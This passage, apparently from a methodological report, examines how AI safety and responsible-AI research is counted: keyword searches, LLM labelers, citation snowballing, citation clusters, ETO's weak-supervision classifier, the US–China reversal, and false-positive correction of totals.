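
Other counts suggest the true shares are much higher. Roytburg and Miller kept 814 of 890 FAccT papers and 535 of 583 AIES papers, or about 92% of the combined total. Silva's final classification puts about 88% of the papers at FAccT, AIES and a smaller conference, EAAMO, under ethics or safety. If Roytburg and Miller's shares are right, and the AI Index search matched no irrelevant papers, the search found about 74% of the relevant papers at FAccT and 60% at AIES. These estimates are rough because Roytburg and Miller's figures cover several years, while the AI Index shares cover only 2025.

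Most of the missing papers are probably about institutions and people. Silva notes that ethics papers at FAccT and AIES are spread across governance, participation and accountability. Stanford HAI's list includes "data governance" but neither "governance" nor "accountability", even though accountability is part of FAccT's name. Roytburg and Miller's list includes "AI governance", "algorithmic accountability", "human rights" and "labor rights". Their keywords alone matched about 95% of the papers at the two conferences.

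Definitions explain part of the gap. Stanford HAI says its four subtopics aren't exhaustive, and a study of how companies pay data labelers wouldn't clearly fit any of them. Even so, 1,521 is probably too low for responsible AI as the report defines it. The gap may be larger or smaller at the large technical conferences, where papers cover different subjects and use different terms.

### The reversal between the United States and China

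The latest edition of the AI Index also breaks down its count of responsible AI papers by country. The United States had 788 papers in 2024 and 394 in 2025, while China went from 322 to 812. The American share of the papers fell from 62% to 26%, and China's rose from 25% to 53%.

The previous edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), counts 669 papers for the United States and 268 for China in 2024. Both editions report the same 2024 total of 1,278 papers, but the newer one counts more of them toward each country.

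| | United States | China | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as published in 2025 | 669 | 268 | 1,278 |
| 2024, as published in 2026 | 788 | 322 | 1,278 |
| 2025, as published in 2026 | 394 | 812 | 1,521 |

The revision raised the American figure by 18% and the Chinese figure by 20%, possibly because Stanford HAI found affiliations for papers that had lacked them. In its general count of AI publications, Stanford HAI credits a paper to every country where an author works and marks papers without affiliations as "Unknown". Filling in missing affiliations would raise both countries' totals by similar proportions. The appendix doesn't specify whether the responsible AI count follows the same rule.

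The revision makes little difference to the comparison for 2024, when the United States had about two and a half times as many papers as China in both editions. But it shows that how papers are assigned to countries can change a total by a fifth, which is a reason for caution about the much larger change in 2025.

Stanford HAI calls the reversal sharp but consistent with China's overall lead in AI publications and citations. That lead doesn't explain why the number of US papers would halve in a year when all six conferences accepted more papers. Singapore went from 39 papers to 112 and Hong Kong from 46 to 98, while Canada and Germany stayed level or fell. The 2024 figures here are from the older edition. This pattern could reflect a real shift in who gets papers into these conferences, or a change in how Stanford HAI collected affiliations. Some shift toward China seems likely, but its size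 is much less certain. To settle it, someone would need to reassign both years' papers to countries by a single rule.

The United States still has the most papers from 2019 to 2025 combined, so the leading country depends on whether the count covers one year or all seven.

### Two narrow counts of conference papers

The Tracker uses a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, instead of keywords to sort its 55,794 papers into the four classes introduced earlier. Silva used newer DeepSeek models to sort 69,290 papers into similar classes, drawing on ten conferences: those three, AAAI, three on computational linguistics (ACL, EMNLP and NAACL), and the three on ethics.

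| Year | Tracker, three conferences | Silva's count, ten conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 (0.3%) | not covered |
| 2020 | 26 (0.7%) | 34 (0.5%) |
| 2021–22 | 79 (0.8%) | 126 (0.7%) |
| 2023 | 101 (1.5%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| 2024 | 370 (4.2%) | 580 (4.0%) |
| 2025 | 744 (6.1%) | 1,282 (6.4%) |
| 2026 | 999 (8.3%), without NeurIPS | not covered |

The close agreement between the shares is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because the two counts could easily contain the same mistakes. Both use models from the same developer and similar definitions, and 59% of Silva's papers come from the Tracker's three conferences.

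The Tracker also searched the full text of the safety papers for connections to a list of safety organizations, training programs and funders. It found connections in five of the nine papers from 2019, and in 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text was available, or 16%. Most of the growth has therefore come from researchers outside the established safety organizations, although the search misses some connections.

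The ranking of organizations depends on how the Tracker assigns credit. If each paper counts only for the organization that led it, the research fellowship MATS comes first with 48 papers, and Google DeepMind has 42. If a paper counts for every organization with an author on it, Google DeepMind has 107, OpenAI 74 and Anthropic 51.

### How Silva checked the labels

The second stage of Silva's screening scores each paper the first stage kept by whether safety or ethics is a side note, the main goal, or a goal equal to others. It removes the papers scored as a side note, which made up nearly a third of the safety candidates.

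To test the labels, Silva reran both stages on samples of several hundred papers with a model from another developer, Google's Gemma 4. With the samples weighted to match the full corpus, the two models agreed on 98% of first-stage decisions about whether to keep a paper. They agreed on 85% of second-stage decisions, but most candidates pass that stage, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89 for the first stage but only 0.46 for the second.

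One of the study's two authors then judged the cases where the models disagreed. On the second-stage decision, the author agreed with the original model in 29 of 34 cases. On the first-stage decision, the author agreed with Gemma in 18 of 30, and all 18 were papers that the original model should have dropped. The second stage is meant to catch such papers. The check doesn't cover papers on which both models made the same mistake.

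Silva's main result is that safety overtook ethics in 2025, by 1,282 papers to 1,213. A lead of 69 papers is small for a count that depends on the less reliable second-stage decision. Excluding the three ethics conferences makes the result much firmer, with safety ahead by 1,255 to 836. The number of ethics papers also grew, from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, but their share of all accepted papers stayed roughly level while safety's share rose.

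### A flat 8% or a 25-fold rise

In 2025, responsible AI made up 7.6% of the papers at ICLR, 7.7% at ICML and 8.0% at NeurIPS. Stanford HAI says this share has been flat since 2019. In the Tracker, which covers the same three conferences, safety's share rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026.

The share is roughly flat across the six conferences combined, but not at each conference. Dividing the AI Index totals by Silva's figures for accepted papers gives a combined share of about 9.0% in 2020 and 9.5% in 2025. The 2025 edition of the AI Index reports that the share at NeurIPS fell from 13.8% to 9.0% between 2023 and 2024, while the share at ICML rose from 3.4% to 8.2%. NeurIPS had 89 papers on transparency and explainability in 2022, 183 in 2023 and 83 in 2024. Researchers' interest is unlikely to have doubled and then halved that quickly, so some of the change probably comes from how the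 team collected or matched the papers.

The AI Index's broader scope doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. Responsible AI includes fairness and privacy, and slow growth there could hide fast growth in safety, but the Index's security and safety subtopic also grew slowly. By the same calculation, it went from 3.1% of papers in 2020 to 4.0% in 2025, while the Tracker's share went from 0.7% to 6.1%.

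For 2019, the AI Index counted 162 papers on security and safety, and the Tracker counted nine safety papers. For 2025, the Tracker counted 744 and the AI Index counted 641, although the AI Index covers twice as many conferences. The 2019 AI Index count must include many papers that the Tracker classifies differently, and the 2025 Tracker count must include many that the AI Index puts under another subtopic or misses.

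Interpretability accounts for some of this, since it is the Tracker's largest area of safety research and the AI Index counts it under transparency. But the AI Index search probably misses many recent safety papers entirely. If it had found all of the Tracker's safety papers at the three conferences in 2025, they would make up 6.1 percentage points of the AI Index's roughly 8%, leaving less than two points for fairness, privacy and all other work on explaining models. Silva's ethics class, which is mostly fairness and privacy, made up 4.2% of papers that year at the seven machine learning and computational linguistics conferences. The linguistics conferences may raise that average, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

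The Tracker's factor of 25 depends heavily on its tiny starting number, though the rise itself does not. If the language model had missed nine safety papers in 2019, the true starting share would be twice as high and the growth about 12-fold. Growth measured from 2020 is also about 12-fold.

Silva's two stages show that the growth ratio depends heavily on how strictly a count treats borderline papers. If only papers that passed the second stage are counted, safety's share grew 13-fold. Before that stage, the share was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher every year, which implies a rise from roughly 2% to 8%, or about fourfold. Silva points out that the two lines rise in parallel, and takes this as evidence that the trend is real. That is reasonable for the rise in percentage points, which is about six in both cases.

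The Tracker's rule of one class per paper probably matters less. At most 235 of the 1,521 papers in the AI Index had more than one label in 2025, so this rule alone can't turn a flat trend into a steep one. The rule could have a larger effect if the Tracker put similar papers in different classes in different years.

Some of the measured growth in safety research probably comes from machine learning's general move to large language models, because the definitions date from 2026. Silva's rules would count a researcher's 2019 work on fooling image classifiers as reliability and their 2025 work on jailbreaking chatbots as safety, though the two are much the same kind of work. The Tracker's safety class is called "frontier & misalignment", and few systems from 2019 look like frontier systems now.

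People who worry mainly about catastrophic risk may be happy with this classification, since attacks on capable general-purpose models are closer to what concerns them. But a researcher asked in 2019 to list that year's safety papers would probably have named more than nine. One could measure the effect by adding the reliability class back to safety and plotting their combined share by year. If that share were nearly flat, most of the rise would come from moving papers between classes, whereas a steep climb would mean that most of it was new work.

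Some of the rise appears in all three counts. Between 2023 and 2024, the number of safety papers more than tripled in both narrow counts and nearly doubled in the AI Index's security and safety subtopic. The conferences also grew that year, but the subtopic's share of papers still rose from about 3.2% to 4.4%, so the increase doesn't depend on the narrow definition. In 2025 the subtopic's share fell to 4.0% while both narrow counts kept rising. A keyword list without the newer terms could produce that difference.

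## Expanding from seed papers through citations

An analyst can start from a few seed papers and follow citation links to find the rest of the field. This can find safety papers that contain none of the words on a keyword list, because they usually still cite earlier safety papers, and later ones may cite them. *Cascading Citation Expansion* (Chen, 2018) traces the idea to Eugene Garfield, who proposed indexing citations because relevant papers often use different words.

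### From seeds to a corpus

Researchers often call the procedure snowballing. It has five steps:

1. Choose the seed papers.
2. Work backward by collecting the papers that the seeds cite.
3. Work forward by collecting the papers that cite the seeds.
4. Decide which of these candidates to admit, and add them to the set.
5. Repeat from the newly admitted papers until a round finds nothing new or reaches a limit.

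*Guidelines for Snowballing in Systematic Literature Studies* (Wohlin, 2014) recommends examining each paper in full before admitting it to the set. A wrongly admitted paper brings in others through its citations, and the analyst then has to remove those too. Full examination is practical for dozens of papers, but a count of thousands usually needs an automatic rule, such as requiring that a minimum share of a paper's references be to papers already in the set.

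Suppose a candidate paper has 40 references, 4 of which are in the set. Its share is 4 ÷ 40, or 10%, so it passes a 5% threshold but fails a 15% one. If three more of its references enter the set in the current round, its share rises to 7 ÷ 40, or 17.5%, and it passes the 15% threshold in the next round.

The threshold can also be a number of links. *CitNetExplorer* (2014), which presents a program for analyzing citation networks, defines a core publication as one with at least a chosen number of citation links to other core publications. The two kinds of rule can select different papers. A long survey with 300 references, 10 of them to the set, fails a 5% threshold but passes a minimum of three links. A short paper with 10 references, one of them to the set, passes the 5% threshold but fails the three-link minimum.

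On a narrow topic, following citations soon stops turning up relevant papers. Wohlin tested the procedure on studies of whether companies can estimate software costs as well from other companies' data as from their own. Wohlin accepted 3 of 13 candidates as seeds, then 7 of 25 in the first round, 1 of 223 in the second and none of 33 in the third. The result matched what two earlier reviews had found by searching databases. Reaching that end point is much harder for AI safety, because its papers constantly cite general work on machine learning.

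### Drift into general machine learning

The size of the corpus depends heavily on how well known the seed papers are. *Trustworthy Domain-Specific AI for Structured Knowledge Retrieval and Reasoning* (2026) points out that one highly cited seed can lead to thousands of papers, while several niche seeds may lead to only a few.

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025) started from 11 widely cited papers on language processing, including the ones that introduced the models BERT, Llama and GPT-4, and found 223,078 works citing them. It then filtered this deliberately broad pool down to 2,782 publications on security. A safety count could end up with the same pool by accident. A seed paper on jailbreaking may well cite the GPT-4 report, and following citations back to that report and then forward to the works that cite it would bring in a large part of all language model research.

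Requiring a minimum share of a paper's references to be to papers already in the set slows this drift but doesn't prevent it, because the set already contains mistakes after the first round. For example, the first round might admit 100 papers, 30 of which are about general machine learning rather than safety. If a paper on faster training has 40 references, 3 of them to those 30 papers, its share is 7.5%. It passes a 5% threshold in the second round even if it cites no safety papers. Measuring every candidate against the original seeds would avoid this problem, but it would also miss safety papers that cite few of the seeds.

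Chen followed citations forward from a 1990 paper on latent semantic indexing, a technique for finding documents by meaning instead of exact words. To keep the numbers manageable, Chen added at most ten of the papers citing each article, chosen by how often others had cited them. The search reached recommender systems and then the mathematics of networks, and by 2017 the active research areas had "drifted away" from the original topic. This was useful to Chen, who was tracing how ideas develop, but most of those papers would be errors in a count of research on latent semantic indexing.

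Adding papers that cite the seed papers may bring in more off-topic work than adding papers the seeds cite. In *A narrowing of AI research?* (2020), papers that cited a sample of AI papers were less likely to be in the study's AI corpus than papers the sample cited, possibly because many of the citing papers apply AI methods in other fields.

Reading the candidates removes most of this noise, but there is a lot of it. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe. Nine seed papers on AI safety led to 807 papers, and the reported figures imply that about 36 of these passed screening. A separate backward search from 41 papers found in databases produced 1,070 more, of which 46 passed. Only about 4% passed in each case. Many of the rejected papers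 were probably about AI safety in some other sense, so a count of the whole field would keep more of them.

### CSET's search for safety clusters

Another approach is to divide the whole research literature into clusters of papers joined by dense citation links, and then pick out the clusters that concern safety. Toner and Acharya (2022) did this in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, using the research clusters in CSET's Map of Science.

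They began with three documents that summarized the field: a post by DeepMind's safety researchers, a list of research topics from a fellowship run by the funder Open Philanthropy, and a literature review on the safety of artificial general intelligence. From these and the papers they cite, Toner and Acharya drew three categories:

- robustness, which concerns systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, including under attack
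- interpretability, which tries to make the inner workings of models understandable
- reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be instead of having people specify it directly

They used the documents to choose keywords, not as a starting point for following citations. The keyword list included "adversarial example", "interpretab*" and "inverse reinforcement learning". It left out "distributional shift" because researchers use that term throughout machine learning.

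Toner and Acharya then narrowed the clusters in three stages. They first kept the 42 in which at least 5% of the papers contained a keyword and at least 50% were AI papers. Next, they read the titles of 20 to 30 recent papers from each, which left 13 clusters. Finally, they read a random sample of titles and abstracts from each remaining cluster and dropped any where less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

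| Category | Main subject of the cluster | Papers | Estimated share relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail) | 4,406 | 96% |
| Robustness | Adversarial examples, poisoned training data and backdoors | 967 | 82% |
| Robustness | Testing and verification | 781 | 79% |
| Interpretability | Making models, especially neural networks, easier to understand | 3,521 | 86% |
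| Interpretability | Extracting decision rules from neural networks | 1,483 | 79% |
| Reward learning | Robots that learn from people and work with them | 2,252 | 68% |
| Reward learning | Inferring goals from behavior, and learning from human feedback | 1,352 | 81% or 56% |
| Reward learning | People teaching robots | 435 | 62% or 59% |

The estimates have a margin of 10 percentage points either way. The last two clusters have two figures because the main text and the appendix differ.

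The low 5% threshold makes the method useful because, when a few papers in a cluster use a listed term, their citation links can lead to many related papers that use other words. Toner and Acharya also searched for Chinese translations of the keywords and found no further clusters.

The study compared the eight clusters with nearly 2,000 clusters made up mostly of AI papers, over 1.9 million papers in total, and concluded that safety may be less than 1% of AI research. The United States led in all three categories. China's robustness research was growing quickly, but the country was far behind in interpretability, where the European Union was a close second. The gap between countries therefore depends partly on which topics a count includes.

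### Papers wrongly inside and outside the clusters

Counting a whole cluster includes the unrelated papers in it. Multiplying each cluster's size by its estimated share of relevant papers gives a total of about 12,400 to 12,700, depending on which figures are right for the two disputed clusters. So roughly 2,500 to 2,800 of the 15,197 papers, or 16% to 19%, don't belong even under Toner and Acharya's own definition.

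One borderline decision can also determine whether a whole cluster is counted. Toner and Acharya were unsure whether to include research on robots that learn by copying demonstrations, since much of it didn't seem aimed at giving systems better goals, but they did include it. Such work makes up most of the largest reward learning cluster. If they had excluded it, that cluster would probably have fallen below the 40% threshold, removing 2,252 papers from the count.

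Selecting clusters can also miss safety papers that sit in other clusters. Toner and Acharya's estimates imply that the five clusters they dropped at the last stage contained about 530 relevant papers. The dropped clusters were 12% to 28% relevant and the ones they kept were all at least 56%, so any threshold between 28% and 56% would have kept the same clusters.

The rule that at least half of a cluster's papers must be about AI excluded a cluster of 1,268 papers on the risks and future of AI, about 41% of them relevant. That cluster included Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the field's best-known technical agenda. Toner and Acharya noticed this and described the cluster in an appendix, but their total of 15,197 still leaves it out, while including over 1,000 papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks. Someone using the narrow definition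 would probably rather count the excluded cluster than most of the included ones.

The count's precision is fairly well established, but its recall is not, because nobody knows how many safety papers are in the rest of the map. Toner and Acharya give the example of reward learning research that might fall in a cluster on ordinary reinforcement learning. If just 1% of the papers in the other AI clusters were about safety, that would be nearly 19,000 papers, more than the eight clusters contain in total.

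The clusters also change as new papers add citation links. CSET updated the map in August 2021, before the study came out, and the original eight clusters no longer exist in the same form. According to ETO's *Documentation*, the current map has nearly 92,000 clusters and groups papers by similar text as well as by citations. Its AI safety filter shows every cluster in which at least 10% of recent articles are about safety. The filter is useful for browsing, but adding up the sizes of those clusters could mean counting nine unrelated papers for every safety paper.

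### How two review corpora grew

The 2025 and 2026 reviews by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh relied much less on citations. The table shows how many papers came from each source.

| Stage | Papers |
|---|---|
| 2025: database search | 2,666 |
| 2025: snowballing from 11 seeds | 117 |
| 2025: kept after screening | 383 |
| 2026: added from labs and individual researchers | 1,397 |
| 2026: all safety papers (383 + 1,397) | 1,780 |
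| 2026: ethics papers from AIES (833) and FAccT (937) | 1,770 |
| 2026: full corpus | 3,550 |

In their 2025 review, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh used snowballing to catch influential preprints that the databases didn't cover. Their seeds included *Concrete Problems*, a proposal to supervise AI systems by having them debate each other, early work on inferring goals from behavior, and a survey of machine unlearning, which means making a trained model forget particular data. Such well-known papers must have far more than 117 citing papers between them, so the reviewers evidently selected among these, but the review doesn't state a threshold or the number of rounds.

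Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh then screened the database results and the snowballed papers in the same way, first by title and abstract and then by full text. They removed papers that weren't mainly about AI, didn't give safety as a motivation, or applied only to one narrow domain. Snowballing supplied 4% of the papers they screened, so the keywords had far more influence on the final 383 papers than the seeds did.

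For the 2026 corpus, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used earlier publications to choose which labs' and researchers' websites to search, instead of snowballing further from paper to paper. They applied the same criteria to what they found there. They acknowledge that choosing sources this way may have introduced selection bias.

The ethics papers are the complete proceedings of two conferences, while the number of safety papers depends on which labs and researchers were on the list. The near-equal totals therefore don't show that the two fields are the same size.

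### Seeds from one community

Snowballing works best in a field where everyone cites everyone else. In Wohlin's test, any one of the papers would have led to all the others. But if two groups work on the same problem without citing each other, seeds from one group may never lead to the other. Wohlin therefore advises choosing seeds from every community that might have relevant papers. When the same references keep turning up, it is hard to tell whether the search has found nearly everything or only one group's papers.

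*A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) simulates leaving out one seed paper at a time. Overall coverage stayed above 95% whichever seed was missing, but some categories depended on a single seed, so a total can look stable even when it leaves out almost all of one part of the field. The simulation used assumed probabilities, with a 90% chance that a seed leads to a paper in its own category and a 3% chance that it leads to one in an unrelated category, so it doesn't show how common this problem is.

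Seeds can also influence what a review concludes about a field. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked what alignment researchers mean by human values. Their four seeds all come from research on training AI systems with human feedback. They collected 576 papers that cited the seeds, sorted them by citation count, and kept 94 that dealt substantively with value alignment. Most of these didn't define values and relied heavily on people's preferences as a substitute.

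That may well be true of mainstream alignment research, which Smart and colleagues set out to study. But papers that cite work on learning from preferences are especially likely to talk about preferences. The keyword search by McKinlay and colleagues also led to virtue ethics and the social contract.

The 2026 corpus was collected mainly from prominent labs, so it is also likely to leave out much of the safety research done elsewhere. About 78% of its safety papers came from a list of labs and individuals that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Redwood Research and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yet the Tracker could connect only 16% of the 2026 safety papers it checked to the organizations, training programs and funders on its own list, which differs from the one used for the corpus.

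### New and rarely cited papers

A backward search can't find a paper that nobody has cited yet. A forward search can, as long as the new paper cites something in the set. One of the 11 papers in Wohlin's test had no citations from the other ten, and only the forward search found it. (The earlier reviewers had concluded that this paper shouldn't have been included anyway, because of the type of analysis it used.)

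Many analysts then rank candidates by citations, as Smart and colleagues did and as Chen did with the limit of ten, and so lose new papers again. This is reasonable for a study of influential work, but a count should include papers that nobody has read. Papers that cite little formal research are also hard to find through citations, and forum posts are mostly missing from citation indexes. The databases take time to catch up even on ordinary papers, and ETO advises caution with the map's data for the last one or two years.

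Citation thresholds can also distort apparent growth. In 2016 there were few safety papers to cite, so a typical safety paper might have had 1 among its 40 references, or 2.5%. A similar paper in 2025 might have had 10, or 25%. A 15% threshold would miss the first and admit the second, so recall would rise over time and the field would seem to grow faster than it did. In the most recent years, missing citations would lower the count, so it could climb too steeply and then level off even if researchers kept publishing more each year.

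## Counting with trained classifiers and language models

A trained classifier labels each paper from its text, so it can count a safety paper that nobody has cited yet. ETO's totals, probably the most widely quoted figures on the size of the field, come from a classifier. More recent counts use general-purpose language models, which can apply a written definition without training examples. Either method can label a huge number of papers, but few AI papers are about safety, so even a small error rate can distort the total.

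### How ETO built its classifier

ETO staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and labeled each one as AI safety research or not. Some of the articles came from the general AI literature, and others from conferences, workshops and repositories where safety research was likely to appear. If safety is about 2% of AI research, a random sample of the same size would have contained fewer than 60 safety papers.

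Even 2,806 examples are not many for training a classifier, so ETO used a technique called weak supervision. Analysts write many rough rules, known as labeling functions, and software combines them into provisional labels for papers that nobody has read. The work had five steps:

1. ETO added 15,000 unlabeled AI articles to the labeled ones and split them all into a development set (15%), a validation set (15%) and a training set (70%).
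2. Its analysts developed 83 labeling functions on the development set. Each one votes that a paper is about safety, votes that it isn't, or abstains. ETO required a precision of at least 74%.
3. The software combined the votes into a "weak" label for each paper in the training set.
4. ETO trained a logistic regression model on the weak labels. A model of this type gives each feature of a paper a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability.
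5. ETO tested the model on the validation set, then ran it on the English-language AI articles in its Merged Academic Corpus.

Of the 83 functions, 69 searched a paper's title, abstract, venue or year for keywords, text patterns or dates. The other 14 used groups of articles with similar wording. In the development set, the average paper received votes from about five functions, and votes conflicted on roughly one paper in ten.

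The classifier therefore relies partly on keywords, but it can also flag papers that no function matched. Suppose one function votes for any paper containing "adversarial example". Many of those papers will also contain "perturbation", so the model can learn to give that word some weight. It has much less to learn from when the functions match none of a topic's vocabulary. ETO described this method in June 2023 and still describes it in its current documentation, so the classifier may be weaker on topics whose vocabulary spread later.

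### How well the classifier matches people

On the validation set, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. ETO also reports an F1 score, which combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 76.3%

If precision and recall were the same across the whole literature, the errors would nearly cancel, and the count would be about 9% too high (0.798 ÷ 0.731). But the validation set was small. If ETO split the labeled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the set contained about 420 of them, and each score has a margin of error of roughly ±7 percentage points.

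The scores also depend on whose labels ETO treats as correct. Other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles and agreed with the first label 75% of the time. ETO's scores imply that about 31% of the validation articles were about safety. If the 256 articles had the same mix, two people labeling at random in those proportions would agree 57% of the time, so Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be only about 0.4.

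People would probably disagree about fewer than a quarter of all AI papers, because most are obviously not about safety and ETO's sample had an unusual number of borderline ones. But the size of the count depends on how borderline papers are classified.

ETO's scores imply that the classifier matched the staff's labels about 85% of the time, more often than the second group of researchers did. This doesn't show that the classifier applies the definition better than those researchers, because ETO tuned the labeling functions to its own staff's labels. The classifier therefore learned one group's reading of the definition and would probably score lower against the other group's labels.

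### ETO's totals

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in April 2024, gave the first total in this table. The last row comes from the country tables on the Almanac's current pages.

| Period | Safety articles | Growth over the period | Share of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 315% | 2% |
| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 312% | About 2% |
| 2019–2024 | 55,000 to 57,500 (implied) | – | About 3% (implied) |

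ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with American authors for 2019 through 2024 and gives this as 21% of the total, which, allowing for rounding, implies a total of 55,000 to 57,700. Germany's 2,588 articles, given as 5% of the total, lower the upper limit slightly. The same method applied to ETO's page on AI as a whole gives 1.80 to 1.88 million articles, so safety's share is now between 2.9% and 3.2%.

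Part of the increase from 2% to 3% is due to rounding, because the first figure was close to rounding up. ETO's *The state of global AI research* puts the number of AI articles for 2017 through 2022 at about 1.2 million, and 30,000 is 2.5% of that. ETO also changed the database's sources in October 2025, so some of the remaining increase may not come from new research.

Growth of 315% means researchers published just over four times as many safety papers in 2022 as in 2017. AI research as a whole more than doubled over the same years, so safety's share of it roughly doubled at most.

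### Whether the date rules affect growth

Some of the labeling functions used publication dates. ETO hasn't specified how many, or what the rules were. One might, for example, have voted against every paper from before 2015 because few people worked on AI safety then. A rule like that can make individual labels more accurate, but it assumes some of the growth that the count is supposed to measure.

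Suppose the date rules led the classifier to find 60% of the safety papers from 2017 and 80% of those from 2022, with the same precision in both years. The true growth would then be 4.15 × 60 ÷ 80, or about threefold, instead of fourfold.

The real effect could be much smaller. If the final model uses only a paper's text, the date rules can influence it only through words that were more common in some years than others. If every date rule concerned papers from before 2017, they might barely affect growth measured from that year. ETO could measure the effect by removing the date rules, retraining the model and comparing the two growth rates.

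### How the 2% figure spread

ETO first gave its 2024 findings to Semafor, which used the 2% figure to suggest that there was more talk about AI safety than "hard data". Semafor explained that the definition was broad and that companies also do safety work they don't publish. It also reported that safety made up 5% of AI papers by American authors and 1% of those from China, so the worldwide figure averages very different national ones. Retellings were less precise; for example, DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) gave 2% in its headline and "less than 2%" in its summary, though the true figure was probably a little above 2%.

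The best-known use of the figure is in an article by two dozen prominent researchers that appeared in *Science* in May 2024. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, wrote that "an estimated 1-3% of AI publications are on safety". They cited the Almanac and the 2022 study of research clusters by Toner and Acharya. (Acharya was a co-author of both papers.)

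Toner and Acharya estimated less than 1%, and ETO estimated 2%, so neither source gives the range of 1% to 3%. Bengio and colleagues probably rounded the first figure up and left some room above the second. The range is a fair rough summary of what broad counts had found, and ETO's newer data fall near the top of it.

The article is about extreme risks, including an irreversible loss of control over AI systems, so a reader could easily mistake 1% to 3% for the share of research on those risks. The two sources also count papers on extracting decision rules from neural networks and on bias in credit scoring. The Tracker's narrow count found just under 1% for 2019 through 2023, and it covered only three conferences. However, the research Bengio and colleagues call for also includes robustness, interpretability and reducing bias, so a broad count is reasonable.

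They also ask companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. The 1% to 3% figure counts publications, so it can't show how far spending is from that target. A paper may cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to several million.

### Why validation scores may not hold for the whole literature

A classifier's precision falls when a smaller share of the articles it sorts are relevant. About 31% of ETO's validation articles were about safety, compared with perhaps 2% or 3% of all AI articles.

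The false positive rate is the share of papers outside the field that the classifier wrongly flags. ETO's scores imply a rate of about 13% on the validation set. At that rate, the classifier would have flagged more than 150,000 of the 1.2 million AI papers from 2017 through 2022. It flagged about 30,000, so the rate in the full literature can't be much above 2.5%, even if every flagged paper was a mistake.

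One would expect a lower rate, because a typical AI paper, such as one on predicting crop yields, is easy to reject, while many of the papers in ETO's sample came from places that publish safety research. But the validation scores don't show how much lower the rate is. Recall could also differ, because safety papers in specialist workshops probably use more standard terms than safety papers in applied journals.

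A related classifier did worse on conference papers than on arXiv papers. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) trained a model to recognize AI papers, using as labels the subject tags that authors choose when they post to arXiv, the main preprint repository for the field. On other arXiv papers, the model found 87% of those about AI. It labeled 73% of papers from 13 leading AI conferences as AI. The share was 70% at ICML and 21% at SIGIR, a conference on information retrieval, though some SIGIR papers may not be about AI.

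This matters for the safety count because ETO uses an AI classifier of the same design to screen papers before identifying which are about AI safety. ETO also admits papers that separate models label as language processing, computer vision or robotics, which should recover some of those the AI classifier misses. Papers that fail this first step are missing from both the safety count and the count of all AI research, so the loss affects the number of safety papers more than their share of AI research.

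### How false positives hide growth

The table shows what a classifier with 80% recall and a 1% false positive rate would flag in a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 papers if safety papers made up 1% or 3% of the corpus.

| | True share 1% | True share 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers | 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Safety papers flagged (80%) | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| Other papers wrongly flagged (1%) | 9,900 | 9,700 |
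| Total flagged | 17,900 | 33,700 |
| Precision | 45% | 71% |

The field has tripled, but the count has grown only 1.9-fold, because the first count is almost 80% too high and the second only 12% too high. The number of wrongly flagged papers barely changes, since it depends on the number of papers outside the field, which is nearly the same both times.

Epidemiologists have the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. The standard remedy is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978. It starts from the fact that flagged papers are of two kinds:

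flagged share = true share × recall + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Solving for the true share gives:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (recall − false positive rate)

In the first case, the flagged share is 1.79%, so the true share is (1.79 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or 1%. In the second, the flagged share is 3.37%, so the true share is (3.37 − 1) ÷ (80 − 1), or 3%, and the correction recovers the threefold growth.

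### Applying the correction to ETO's count

ETO's classifier flagged about 2.5% of AI papers from 2017 through 2022. If its recall was 79.8%, as on the validation set, the corrected figures depend on the false positive rate as follows.

| False positive rate | Corrected share | Corrected number of papers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% | 37,600 |
| 0.5% | 2.5% | 30,300 |
| 1% | 1.9% | 22,800 |
| 2% | 0.6% | 7,700 |

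A difference of two percentage points in the false positive rate changes the estimated number of safety papers almost fivefold. The 13% rate from the validation set would give a negative number, so it doesn't apply to the whole literature. Precision would stay at 73.1% across the whole literature only if the false positive rate were about 0.7%, and the true total would then be about 27,500.

Measuring such a low rate requires reading many papers. If someone checked 500 random papers from outside the field and found five that the classifier had wrongly flagged, the estimated rate would be 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from 0.3% to 2.3%. For ETO's count, that range would allow a true share from 0.3% to 2.8%.

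Precision is much easier to measure directly. Checking a few hundred random papers from the 30,000 the classifier flagged would give its precision to within about five percentage points. Multiplying the count by that precision and dividing by recall would correct the total. ETO acknowledges that the classifier "sometimes produces false positives", but the scores in its documentation come only from the validation set.

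The correction also needs the right error rates for each year or country. If the false positive rate stayed constant while safety's share rose, ETO's growth figures are too low. The date rules could have made them too high, and there is no good basis for saying which effect is larger. The correction also does not identify which papers were misclassified.

### Language models as labelers

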